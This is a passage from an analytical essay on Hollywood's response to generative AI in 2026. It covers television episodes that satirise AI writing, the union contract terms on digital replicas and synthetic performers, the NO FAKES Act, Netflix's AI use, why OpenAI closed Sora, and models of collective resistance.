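Statsky also wrote about the episode on Instagram, in a post that Autostraddle quotes at length. Directing for the first time had made her nervous and unsure, she wrote, and overcoming that doubt "IS the process of creating anything worth creating". She wrote that smoothing that process with automation makes it "emptier, soulless". Moore had spoken of the soul to reassure, while Statsky was warning that artists could lose it by their own choice. Both can be true, but a film-maker who followed Moore's advice would need to know which parts of the work to keep away from AI, and Moore did not discuss that.

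Einbinder was harsher than her character. At the same press conference, she called the people who make AI "losers" who had wanted all their lives to be special and were not, and said she wanted to put their heads in the toilet and flush. SlashFilm presents this as an attack on anyone who embraces generative AI, which would include Moore, but the words it quotes are about those who make it. Einbinder also said that the makers were trying to rob creative people of their gifts, "and you can't", a point on which she and Moore agreed.

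### How reviewers took it

Critics mostly liked the episode and noticed how blunt it was. The A.V. Club gave it a B+ and thought the writers had put their view of AI "in bold letters", when they might have been subtler in earlier seasons. SlashFilm found Ava's speech "extremely on the nose" but necessary. Autostraddle acknowledged that some viewers might find the episode heavy-handed, but welcomed its hard stance after seeing mixed messages about AI in other series. One of its readers had watched nervously, expecting the sort of compromise most comedies would have reached.

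Statsky's general rule for the show, given in On Story's *Inside the Writer's Room*, is that neither Deborah nor Ava "should be completely right or completely wrong". The AI episode follows this rule better than its reputation suggests. Sweeney gets no good arguments, but he is a guest, and the rule covers only Deborah and Ava. Ava gets the best speech on the subject but persuades nobody. She also overreaches by comparing the technology to rape, a line that TheWrap quotes but that is missing from the long extract SlashFilm offered as an answer to Moore.

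Reviewers disagreed about who changes Deborah's mind. Autostraddle thought Ava chose the wrong arguments, because environmental damage and lost jobs won't move a committed capitalist who flies by private jet. In its view, Sweeney loses the deal himself by suggesting that Deborah will need his app. The A.V. Club attributed Deborah's refusal to Ava's years of influence. These accounts are compatible, since Ava's lectures fail but Deborah may value the work as much as she does partly because she has been doing it with Ava.

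A professor of disability studies develops that second view in Synapsis (2026), an online publication on health and the humanities. The professor argues that Deborah has learned from Ava that good comedy comes out of friction between people, and that the slowness of their work together is part of its value. The essay connects this to the series finale, in which Deborah, who has cancer, is about to end her life in Switzerland but changes her mind so that she and Ava can write another hour of jokes, about being ill. The professor concludes that AI cannot reach experience, above all that of living in a body that goes wrong. Moore was equally sure that machines lack something essential, but she placed the source of art in the soul and "not the physical".

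### A sitcom written by AI

*The Comeback*, an HBO comedy by Lisa Kudrow and Michael Patrick King, ended on 10 May, two days before Moore spoke. Its last season bears more directly than *Hacks* on Moore's statement that there "really isn't anything to fear". Kudrow plays Valerie Cherish, a sitcom actor always on the verge of success, who gets the lead in a new network comedy, *How's That?!* Software writes the scripts. Valerie has to hide this from the press and the rest of the cast, so those who know call the software "Al", like the man's name.

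At first Al does well, and its fifteen alternative lines rescue a weak scene. The director James Burrows, who worked on *Cheers* and plays himself, still quits. He calls the writing "good but never going to be great" because he saw every joke coming. He says only a group of unhappy writers turning their pain into jokes can surprise anyone. Al's next script makes no sense and puts Valerie's character in jail for no reason. She complains to one boss after another, but none of them minds.

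In the finale, a human writer saves the show when it runs out of computing power, and Valerie lets this slip to the press. The studio's boss is furious. According to Pajiba, he argues that sitcoms might be better with real writers, but they only have to be good enough. TV Insider reports that *How's That?!* gets a second season.

Burrows's speech on the sitcom set is close to Moore's claim about the soul. The studio boss more or less agrees but keeps using Al. SlashFilm made the same objection to Moore, and Deborah's faith that good writers are safe doesn't answer it. The objection rests on a guess about viewers, however. Kudrow told TheWrap that younger people can tell when something is AI and "don't like it", and that the audience will decide. If she is right, work that is only "good enough" may not satisfy viewers.

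Kudrow and King did not use the story to give advice. One of the human showrunners in the series refuses to teach Al to write better, saying she will not help "build the scaffold that kills my profession", but her refusal doesn't stop the show. A critic in The A.V. Club's *Anatomy Of A Finale* notes that King has no solution to AI, but praises the series for making clear how catastrophic relying on it could be. King told TheWrap that he and his colleagues were "reporting what's happening" and did not know what would come next.

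King also said, as Moore and Sweeney did, that AI "is here", but he did not predict that anyone would lose. He recalled that television writers had once expected reality shows to put an end to scripted ones, and that reality had instead become just "a wing on a house called television". In the same article, Patrick Schumacker, who helps run the school comedy *Abbott Elementary*, sounded much more like Moore. He said AI felt "inevitable" and "somehow we're going to have to embrace it". His show had just ended its season with teachers saving their jobs from AI-run online classes.

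## Had Hollywood done enough to protect itself?

Moore's "probably not" was a fair assessment on 12 May 2026. Film and television writers and actors each had a contract that limited how studios could use AI, and the actors had just negotiated stronger terms that would start in July. But the contracts bound only the companies that had signed them, and neither settled whether AI developers could train on old films and scripts. Congress had not given Americans a general right to control copies of their faces and voices. By December the actors' new terms were in force, but the bill to create that right had stalled in the Senate.

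### What the 2023 strikes won

The unions negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios, streaming services and production companies. The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that under the AMPTP's 2023 contract with the writers, AI is not a writer. Without that rule, a studio could have used AI to produce a script and then paid a writer a rewrite fee to fix it, which is lower than the fee for a new script. Instead, the studio has to treat that person as the script's first writer. It must also tell writers when the material it gives them comes from AI. It can't make them use AI, though they may choose to if the company agrees.

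Studios can still generate scripts under these rules, but they lose much of the saving once they bring in a writer, and copyright gives them a reason to bring one in. Most countries grant copyright only to human authors, so a studio might not own a script that software wrote alone. The lawyer Susan Abramovitch suggests that the AMPTP may have had this in mind when it accepted that people would revise AI drafts. Abramovitch also credits the WGA with preventing studios from training AI on scripts without permission, but the guild says it only reserved the right to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law.

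Actors were most worried about digital replicas. The Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards* reports that the studios wanted to scan extras, pay them for half a day and then use the scans for any purpose, including training AI. SAG-AFTRA's negotiators made a similar accusation, but the AMPTP denied proposing this, as the encyclopedia entry *No Fakes Act* notes. The final contract requires consent and pay for replicas. It also stops a studio from scanning an extra on Monday to avoid hiring that person for the rest of the week, according to SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*. Members ratified the contract on 5 December 2023, with 78.33% in favour (DLA Piper, 2023).

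The 2023 contract was weaker on synthetic performers. A studio that wanted to use one had to notify the union and bargain, usually over money, but the union had no veto. If the synthetic performer had a real actor's recognisable eyes, nose, ears or mouth, the studio had to bargain with that actor as well.

Some members on the picket line had demanded a complete ban on AI, but the union never sought one, giving two main reasons. American labour law requires employers to bargain only over pay, hours and working conditions, and nobody was sure how much of AI those subjects covered. A ban would also have bound only the companies that signed the contract. More than two years before Moore spoke, the union had therefore adopted something like the modest version of her advice by accepting that AI would be used in film and striking over the terms.

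### How a consent clause works

Suppose a studio hires an actor to play a pilot in a thriller and wants to scan her to make a digital replica. It must give her at least 48 hours' notice, or tell her when it hires her if the scan is less than 48 hours away. She has to sign or initial her consent separately, so signing the contract as a whole isn't enough. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) explains that the studio must also give her a "reasonably specific description" of what it will do with the replica. If she agrees to its use in a plane crash scene, the studio must pay her for the days she would have had to work in person, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*.

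The studio owns the scan, and two years later it wants to use the replica as a passenger in a comedy. It still needs her consent for the new film and, in most cases, has to pay her again, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024). The union compares this to the older rule that a producer who owns a clip of an actor must get permission and pay to reuse it. So the studio has to describe the new scene to her and get another signature, and she can refuse or hold out for more money. If the studio has sold the scan to another company, the buyer needs her consent too.

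As a partial exception, the studio could have asked for her consent to both films at the start if it had already planned them, but it would have had to name each film and describe how it would use the replica in each. It could not have asked for permission to use her face in unspecified future films.

The clause protects her much better in the second film than in the first. By the time the studio calls about the comedy, she has finished the thriller and been paid for it, so refusing costs her only the new fee. She had less choice before the thriller, because a producer may refuse to hire an actor who won't be scanned. The union admits that the contract did not change this, but argues that actors now at least find out in advance and can decide whether they still want the job. For an unknown actor, that may mean choosing between being scanned and being out of work. Most actors have the least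 bargaining power before filming begins, though a star such as Gal Gadot can bargain hard then.

### What the 2026 contracts changed

WGA members ratified their new contract on 24 April 2026 by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the WGA (2026). The contract had been in force for ten days when Moore spoke, and it runs until 1 May 2030. It keeps the 2023 terms on AI and adds that a company must notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts, or the films and series made from them, to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers.

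This is a small gain, since the guild can't block the deal and writers have no guaranteed share of the money. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found the guild's summary "fairly light" on AI. The guild had other priorities, including its health fund, which the summary calls "a key focus" of the talks and projects will receive at least $321 million in additional contributions. Work in the industry had shrunk, so fewer writers were paying into the fund while its costs rose.

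The actors got more in the tentative deal they reached on 2 May, which AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026) announced. The vote began two days after Moore's press conference and ended on 4 June, with 91.42% in favour, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The result is weak evidence of what actors thought about the AI terms, because only 19.25% of members voted and they had to accept or reject the whole contract, including a merger of two pension plans.

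The new contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), dated the day before Moore spoke, sets out its terms on AI. The main changes are these:

| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas made from ordinary footage, without a scan | The union defined replicas by the actor's participation, such as a scan | The usual rules on consent and pay apply |
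| Replicas the studio did not make, such as one an actor already owns | The studio needs consent but can negotiate any fee | The studio must pay at least the rate for a day's acting, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live actor would get them |
| Using a replica to dub an actor into another language | The studio does not need consent | The studio needs consent if filming starts on or after 1 July 2027 |
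| Strikes | The studio can use a replica in ways the actor agreed to before the strike | The studio can't use a replica for work that needs consent and that the actor could refuse to do |
| Sale of a replica | The buyer needs the actor's consent | The seller also stays responsible, unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the same duties |
| Synthetic performers | The studio must notify the union and bargain | The performer must also bring "significant additional value" to the film |
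| Licensing performances to train AI | No specific rule | The studio must notify the union of some licences and discuss them on request |

The new contract also requires a studio to have an "articulable business reason" for scanning an actor, though the studio doesn't have to volunteer that reason when hiring. A studio may use a replica to alter a performance without fresh consent if the alteration keeps to what was "scripted", which now means a script the actor received by the last day of filming the scene. This prevents a studio from writing new pages afterwards and claiming that the altered performance followed the script.

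The dubbing rule will matter abroad, but it protects the actor on screen rather than the dubbing artist. If an American star lets a studio use a replica of her voice in French, the French artist who would have dubbed her loses the job and has no say under this contract.

In the most ambitious change, the studios accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and said they did not intend to use a synthetic performer in a role that a person would otherwise play, unless it brought "significant additional value" to the film. To judge that value, a studio has to compare the synthetic performer with a digital replica as well as with a live actor. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that the two kinds of software could do nearly the same things. If so, a synthetic performer will rarely add much that a replica could not, and with a replica, a real actor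 still has to consent and be paid.

That argument is a good one, but it depends on what counts as value, which the contract does not define. A synthetic performer would save a studio money because it never gets tired or asks for a raise. The wording refers to value "to the motion picture", which suggests something on screen and not just a saving, but an arbitrator may have to decide. The arbitrator can make a studio pay more than the wage it avoided by not hiring a human actor for the role.

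The contract's definition of a synthetic performer also leaves out characters voiced by a real person. A studio could therefore generate a character's face and body and hire someone to speak the lines. The union's rules would still cover the voice work, but the actor who might have appeared on camera would lose the part, and the studio would not have to show any additional value.

Dalton (2026) notes in *SAG-AFTRA approves a four-year contract with studios and streamers* that both unions' contracts last four years instead of the usual three. That makes another strike less likely before 2030, which suits both sides. It also means the unions will have to live with any mistake in the AI terms for an extra year, while the technology keeps changing.

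### The law in the United States

State law already protected some performers. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, passed in 2024, gives people a right to their own voice and likeness, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). It also protects record labels that have artists under contract. But laws varied by state. When the 2023 contract was new, SAG-AFTRA warned members that even California, which recognised rights in a dead person's likeness, gave limited protection in films. The union had bargained for a requirement to get consent from an actor's estate partly to fill that gap.

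The main federal proposal is the NO FAKES Act, which takes some of its ideas from Tennessee's law. Senators and representatives from both parties introduced a revised version eight days after Moore spoke, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The bill would treat a person's voice and likeness as a form of intellectual property. It would ban distributing unauthorised replicas or selling products designed mainly to make them, and would require online platforms to take such replicas down. A platform that made no good-faith effort to do so could owe up to $750,000 per work. The bill exempts parody, news and documentaries, and lets people challenge removals they think are mistaken.

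The bill would help many people whom the union contracts don't cover, including performers outside the unions and people who have never acted. But it would not have stopped Tilly Norwood, because a right to one's own likeness doesn't protect against a character who resembles nobody in particular. It also allows replicas that the person has licensed, so it would not help an actor who agrees to one for fear of losing a job.

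The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June. A voice vote doesn't record individual positions, and Roll Call reported that four senators, including Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, had raised concerns, mostly about free speech. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes Passes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, and *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026), from the RIAA, the record industry's trade body, both called the vote unanimous, which makes the bill sound safer than it was.

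On 30 September, Cruz single-handedly blocked the bill on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Blackburn, also a Republican, had presumably tried to pass it without a full vote, the only procedure under which one senator's objection can stop a bill. We can therefore infer little from the block about how many senators support the bill. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

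Blackburn was also working with the White House on a package that would combine the bill with child-safety rules and "preemption", which means that federal law would override some state laws on AI. The RIAA counted support in the White House's AI framework as a point in the bill's favour. But the package could also weaken performers' existing protections, and whether it left them better off overall would depend on which state protections it removed.

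Labelling is a separate problem, because viewers may want to know that a performer is synthetic even if the character copies nobody. In April 2026, members of the House introduced the Protecting Consumers From Deceptive AI Act to develop technical standards for identifying and labelling AI-generated content. The WGA endorsed the bill, which would help audiences avoid synthetic performers but would not stop studios from using them.

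### Britain, France and South Korea

Actors outside the United States were asking for similar laws. Global News' *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet and more sign open letter against AI deepfakes* reports that the two actors signed a letter from Equity, the British performers' union, in December 2026. It called on the UK government to combat "unauthorised and malicious" digital replicas. The letter shows that some famous actors did not regard this fight as lost seven months after Moore spoke. It also suggests that British performers still felt unprotected.

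France and South Korea also warned of the risks AI posed to creativity, at a film summit they led in September. More than 200 guests from dozens of countries attended, including George Clooney and senior executives from Sony Pictures and Disney, according to Digital Journal's *France, SKorea warn at film summit of AI risks to creativity* (2026). The executives' presence matters because their companies will have to follow any resulting rules. But the warning doesn't bind studios, and performers in both countries will need laws or contracts before they can enforce any protections.

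### Prizes for human work

Festivals and awards can also discourage AI by refusing to honour films that use it. Particle.news' *Demi Moore at Cannes Says Hollywood Should Work With AI* repeats the report that Cannes bars generative AI from Competition, but it summarises other coverage, so it does little to resolve the conflicting reports about the festival's rules. It also reports that the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, will require human authorship and human-performed roles under its 2027 rules.

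If those reports are right, a producer who hopes for an Oscar has a reason to hire people. The replica of Val Kilmer, for example, would presumably be ineligible for an acting award. But rules like these give workers no right to consent or to be paid, and they have little effect on films with no chance of winning awards. The makers of *Hell Grind* went to the Cannes market to find buyers, who don't need the film to be eligible for the Palme d'Or.

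### Who and what remain unprotected

The biggest gap is AI training. Neither union's contract prevents an AI company from copying existing films and scripts. The new clauses on licensing apply only when a studio makes a deal. The actors' version is narrower because it covers only paid licences to unaffiliated companies for AI systems that the public can buy or use. That clause would not require a studio to tell SAG-AFTRA if it trained a private tool on its own films.

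Writers and actors are also in a weak position to sue, because studios usually own the films and scripts they commission. In December 2024 the WGA wrote to the heads of seven large companies, including Disney and Netflix, urging them to stop AI companies from taking writers' work. A studio that sues may win money that it doesn't have to share. If it licenses the work instead, it only has to notify the writers' guild and hold a discussion.

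The unions have therefore supported other people's lawsuits. In October 2026, the WGA joined SAG-AFTRA and the directors' and musicians' unions in backing The New York Times against Microsoft and OpenAI. They argued that AI developers had used their members' scripts, programmes and music without consent. The dispute is partly about "fair use", an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. The WGA had earlier supported Reuters against Ross Intelligence, which had trained its AI on Reuters' legal material, after a trial court rejected Ross's fair-use defence. The ruling was a useful precedent for the unions, but it doesn't settle their case because Ross had built a legal search tool, not a generative system.

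The contracts also leave out most people who work in film outside the United States, and Americans working for companies that have not signed. Even work for the big studios can fall outside the normal terms. Vertical programmes, which are short dramas made for phones, currently come under a separate agreement with negotiable rates and fewer protections. If the studios start making them on more than an experimental basis, SAG-AFTRA can ask to discuss terms. If the talks fail, it can only publish advice under this provision for actors negotiating on their own.

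### How strict should the limits be?

The AMPTP, which represents the studios, praised the actors' contract and the writers' agreement in a statement to TheWrap as examples of "practical solutions". The studios did not use the ratification of the actors' contract to argue against stricter rules. But some of the reasons a studio might give for opposing them are easy to find, and the unions accept part of that argument.

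One reason is cost. Ted Sarandos, the co-chief executive of Netflix, said in 2025 that the company had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in the Argentine series *The Eternaut* because the scene would otherwise have been too expensive for the show. If that is true, a ban would have deprived viewers of the scene without giving anyone work on it. The argument is much weaker when a studio would otherwise have hired someone. The new rule on synthetic performers reflects this difference, since it applies only to roles that a person would otherwise play.

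Studios also have to compete with companies that haven't signed any agreement, a point SAG-AFTRA itself made when it explained why it had not sought a ban. This is a serious objection to banning a technology from film altogether, because the work might move to producers who ignore the ban. It is less convincing as an objection to requiring consent, because asking an actor to sign takes little effort, and if the actor refuses, the studio can hire someone else.

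Free speech gives film-makers another reason to resist some limits. A satire or a film about a real politician may need to imitate someone who would never agree to it. The actors' 2023 contract already made exceptions for such uses when the studio had created the replica without the actor's participation. Tech companies are divided over the NO FAKES Act. NetChoice, which represents some of them, told Roll Call that the threat of penalties would lead platforms to remove lawful material. TikTok and YouTube supported the bill even though they would have to carry out the removals. Their support makes the bill harder to dismiss as unworkable, although large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

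The unions argue that protection has to come early. Sean Astin, the president of SAG-AFTRA, said that protecting the profession "means preparing for change before it arrives". The union bargained over synthetic performers in 2023, when it knew of no widespread plan to use them. Tilly Norwood appeared two years later. If the union had waited until then, it would have had no rule to strengthen in 2026 and would have had to win its first one from studios that already knew what the technology could do.

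## Is fighting AI a battle that Hollywood will lose?

Moore's prediction is right if she meant that Hollywood can't make generative AI disappear, but wrong if she meant that no use of it can be resisted, because people have already stopped or limited some uses. By December 2026 AI was spreading quickly through film production, mostly in work that viewers are unlikely to notice. OpenAI had closed its best-known video product, though protest had little to do with the closure.

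### Three claims about resistance

The start of her answer combines three claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will uninvent AI | Companies keep building it after particular products fail | The software and the skill to make it disappear |
| Nobody can refuse or limit particular uses of AI in film | Contracts, protests and lawsuits keep failing to stop those uses | Somebody stops a use that a company or its customers wanted |
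| Opposition only breeds more opposition | The other side becomes less willing to compromise after a strike or protest | The other side makes concessions and goes on cooperating |

Almost certainly, nobody will uninvent AI, because companies in several countries know how to build it. That doesn't mean nobody can limit it. Most cinemas no longer let people smoke, even though nobody can uninvent the cigarette.

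The claim that matters most to film workers is that fighting particular uses of AI will fail. One success is enough to disprove it as an absolute rule. The weaker claim, that resistance usually fails, is harder to test because failures are less visible than successes. For example, an unknown actor who signs a bad contract rarely makes the news.

### Where AI has spread

Netflix's purchase of InterPositive in early 2026 is the best evidence that AI is spreading in Hollywood. The actor and director Ben Affleck founded the AI company in 2022, and he said its software could compensate for missing shots, fix incorrect lighting and replace backgrounds. Netflix paid up to $600 million, according to *‘He’s an analog man in a digital AI world’* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

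In July, Netflix told shareholders that productions had used generative AI in "roughly 300 of our titles" so far that year. Most of this use was in post-production, the work after filming. According to Engadget's *Netflix says it's already used AI in 'roughly 300' titles this year* (2026), the company named three titles with "highly complex sequences" made this way: *Glory* from India, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil and *The American Experiment* from the United States. Fortune (2026) reports that Netflix also made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast and at half the cost.

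The figure of 300 shows how widely Netflix's productions use AI, but not how much each one uses it. A series with one corrected shot could count the same as one with long generated sequences. Netflix also had a reason to impress investors, since its revenue growth was slowing, but a public company takes a legal risk if it misleads shareholders, so the count is probably accurate.

The effect on jobs is harder to measure. If AI halves the cost of an effects shot, a studio can hire fewer artists or order more shots. Netflix said that some productions would have had to scale back important sequences without AI, which suggests that some of the work would not otherwise have been done. Albert Cheng, who runs Amazon MGM's AI studio, told an interviewer that "we can actually fit five movies into what we would typically spend on one." If Amazon made all five, it would spend the same total, but each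 film's budget would cover about a fifth as much work, and some of that money would go to software companies.

*Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art* (Lang, 2026) contrasts Disney's growing investment in AI with its layoffs. The contrast is fair, but it doesn't show that AI caused the layoffs, since studios were also cutting costs for other reasons.

Three individual films attracted more attention than Netflix's 300 titles, but they are weaker evidence:

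- ***As Deep as the Grave*** has a digital replica of Val Kilmer. The film-makers had cast Kilmer years earlier, but he became too ill to work and died in 2025. The writer and director, Coerte Voorhees, said that "this is what Val wanted". Few productions will have a story like this one, so it says little about what studios will do with actors who are alive and available.
- ***Misaligned*** will be the first feature film to star Tilly Norwood, according to Euronews' *‘Misaligned’* (2026). The company behind it, Particle6, also created Norwood. A company that casts its own character does not show that other producers want to hire it.
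- ***Bitcoin***, Doug Liman's thriller with Gal Gadot, is the most relevant to ordinary film work. The producers told British actors in a casting call that they would perform on a capture stage and "not in any locations", and that AI might "adjust" some performances, as Tangermann reports. The limits that Gadot's lawyers secured do nothing for the people who would have found, dressed and lit the locations.

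Most actors were still wary of AI when Moore spoke in May. That week, Steven Zeitchik of The Hollywood Reporter told ABC that performers who embraced it were "still the exception, not the rule", according to Leib and colleagues. AI was spreading anyway, because studios can use it in post-production without most actors embracing it.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI first showed Sora in early 2024 and released it as a social media app in September 2025. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT did, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

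Users soon made videos of dead celebrities doing outlandish things. AP (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted videos of public figures such as Michael Jackson and Mister Rogers only after their families' estates and an actors' union protested. It also paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter Bernice complained. These protests stopped something the software could do and users wanted, which refutes the claim that nobody can limit particular uses of AI. But the people in the videos were famous, and the restrictions applied to only one company's product.

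In December 2025, Disney agreed to let Sora's users make videos with more than 200 of its characters for three years, and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The agreement excluded actors' faces and voices. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that Disney would receive warrants (rights to buy OpenAI shares) instead of a cash licence fee. Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, defended the deal by arguing that AI's advance was inevitable. "It's going to happen regardless," he said, adding that Disney would rather take part than be disrupted (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Bob Iger says Disney’s $1 billion deal with OpenAI is an ‘opportunity’*).

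On 24 March 2026, less than four months later, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app shut on 26 April, and outside developers were due to lose access on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (2026). The Disney deal collapsed before any money was paid.

OpenAI closed Sora mainly because it wanted the scarce computing power for more profitable coding and business products, where Anthropic was putting it under pressure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that the app had fallen from about a million users to about 500,000. Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning* draws on the same investigation and says explicitly that neither the bills nor the legal risk from copyright infringement led OpenAI to close the app.

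OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave much the same reason, saying the company needed to "concentrate our compute", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. Altman had an interest in making the closure sound strategic, but the Journal's reporting supports him. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* adds that the Sora team had proposed a new video model, which the company cancelled because training it would cost so much.

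Law and protest probably played smaller parts in Sora's closure. The Decoder lists copyright trouble among OpenAI's problems, along with a fear inside the company that low-quality videos were damaging its brand. Public dislike may have contributed to that fear and to the fall in users. Sora's closure shows that an AI product can fail, but none of these accounts says that campaigners forced it, so it doesn't show that people can defeat an AI product by fighting it.

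404 Media concluded more broadly that the "disaster" showed AI would not save Hollywood. It pointed out that other attempts to use AI in film had been underwhelming or had failed to find an audience. It also argued that Paramount's debt-laden merger with Warner Bros. made financial sense only if AI made blockbusters drastically cheaper, eliminating many jobs. If that is right, the merged company will be under pressure to use AI whether or not the results are good.

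Disney continued to pursue AI after leaving Sora, and on 9 November it announced a multi-year alliance with Adobe, the maker of Photoshop. Adobe will build private generative models trained on Disney's characters, settings and visual styles (Adobe, 2026). The division that designs Disney's theme parks already uses one to turn hand-drawn sketches into finished concept art. In its press release, Adobe calls the models "human-centered and artist-led" but does not say how many artists Disney will need.

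Sora may come back. In October, OpenAI was discussing handing it to a start-up founded by the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and a former Dropbox executive, Sujay Jaswa. The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* had earlier reported that the start-up hoped to win over film-makers. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, says the two sides had not agreed terms and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the trained model.

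Both developments threaten film workers more than the original app did, because studios pay concept artists for their work but would not have paid anyone to make the Mickey Mouse videos that fans made on their phones.

### Do audiences reject AI?

Christopher Nolan, the director of *Oppenheimer*, told AFP in July 2026 that he had never seen a technology so popular with investors and technology companies "that the public has so thoroughly rejected". He cited the term "AI slop", which young people use for low-quality generated material online. Oman Observer's *People 'disdain' AI, says director Christopher Nolan* reports that he also expected AI to produce useful "imaging tools" for film-makers, so he was not predicting that film would do without it.

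According to Dawn, he said on a French podcast a few days later that AI was like a Trojan horse made of glass, because everyone can see what is inside.

If Nolan is right, studios may have to limit AI even if no union makes them. But "thoroughly rejected" is too strong. Chatbots have attracted many millions of users, so people accept some uses of the technology, though they may still dislike it in films. The analytics firm Luminate reported in 2026 that younger generations "consistently lean toward discomfort" with AI in entertainment, which supports Nolan's remark about the young. But discomfort is milder than rejection. Someone uneasy about AI can still watch a Netflix series in which software has corrected the lighting, probably without knowing. A survey to test Nolan's claim would have to ask whether people would skip a film they otherwise wanted to see.

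Nolan's film *The Odyssey* gave his view some support. He shot it on film with practical effects, and it took in $264 million in its opening weekend on a budget of $250 million. Paul Dergarabedian, a box-office analyst, told Osmonbekov that its handmade quality set it apart when "a lot of people are punching in a prompt to create a movie". He saw fans traveling overseas to watch it on 70mm film as proof that audiences will pay more for human craft.

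The film also offered viewers a famous story, Matt Damon and Zendaya, and the director of the *Dark Knight* films, so its success doesn't show that its audience was avoiding AI. Dergarabedian himself said that audiences rarely name the director as their reason for buying a ticket and that Nolan is one of the few exceptions. A less famous director who gave up AI could not expect the same reward. Universal, the studio, also had not recovered its costs in three days, despite what the headline suggests, because cinemas keep a share of ticket sales and the budget excludes marketing.

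There is better evidence that disapproval affects film-makers. Harry Winer, who teaches a class on generative film-making at New York University, said in May that none of his students wanted their names on their projects or a public screening, even though they had chosen to learn the technology, because the reaction on social media was "so destructive". A large company can bear such criticism more easily than a student can, but it may also use AI only where nobody will see it.

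### How a prediction of defeat can come true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a healthy bank that collapses because its customers hear that it is failing and withdraw their money. Ava's accusation of "forced inevitability" in *Hacks* is similar. Moore's prediction could also be self-fulfilling, if people in Hollywood stop fighting AI because they believe they will lose.

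Suppose a studio offers 100 performers a contract with a term they all dislike. Each is afraid to refuse alone and will refuse only if they expect at least 60 others to refuse too.

- If everyone expects defeat and thinks nobody else will refuse, nobody refuses. The studio gets its term, and the pessimists seem to have been right.
- If everyone expects 80 others to refuse, all 100 refuse. The result is even better than they expected.

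The performers, the studio and the contract are the same in both cases. Only the expectations differ.

Suppose a famous actor tells performers the fight is hopeless, and each of them lowers their estimate by ten. If they had expected 80 refusals, they now expect 70, and everyone still refuses. If they had expected 65, they now expect 55, and nobody refuses. A remark like Moore's could therefore make no difference or decide the outcome, depending on how confident performers were beforehand.

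Real performers would not all need the same number of allies. Mark Granovetter, another sociologist, examined such differences in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined a crowd of 100 people in which one will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. But if the person who would have joined after one rioter waits for two instead, only one person riots. The two crowds are almost identical, so we can't infer from a failed protest that most people were against it or that it never had a chance.

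Unions partly solve this problem. A strike vote shows members how many others are willing to refuse before anyone risks a job, and the resulting contract covers everyone, including members who would have given in. In the example, a vote could move the performers from the first outcome to the second without changing anyone's mind about the term.

But the example shows only how a belief can determine whether people refuse. However confident they are, winning also depends on what the studio can do without them.

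Some of the competition is abroad. Before Sora closed, it was only 19th in one independent ranking of video generators, well behind models from the Chinese companies ByteDance and Kling. Early in 2026 the Irish film-maker Ruairi Robinson used a Chinese model to make a convincing video of a fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt, which even a strike by every American actor would not have prevented.

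Producers can also hire people outside the unions. If the studio in the example can find another 100 performers who will sign, the original performers can lose even if they all refuse.

A large company may also be able to wait out a strike more easily than actors who have rent to pay. Netflix expected revenue of at least $50.7 billion in 2026, according to its *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026). But the 2023 strikes cost the studios billions of dollars, which is one reason to expect them to bargain.

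### Is any technology inevitable?

Technological determinism is the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adjust. Most historians and sociologists of technology reject its strong form because people decide what to build, pay for and allow. Sally Wyatt argued in *Technological Determinism Is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism* (2008) that they should still take it seriously because so many people believe it and act on it. She described a "justificatory" kind, which employers use to present job cuts or reorganisation as something technology requires. Iger's defence of the Sora deal fits that description, because "it's going to happen regardless" made Disney's choice to invest sound like an adjustment to events.

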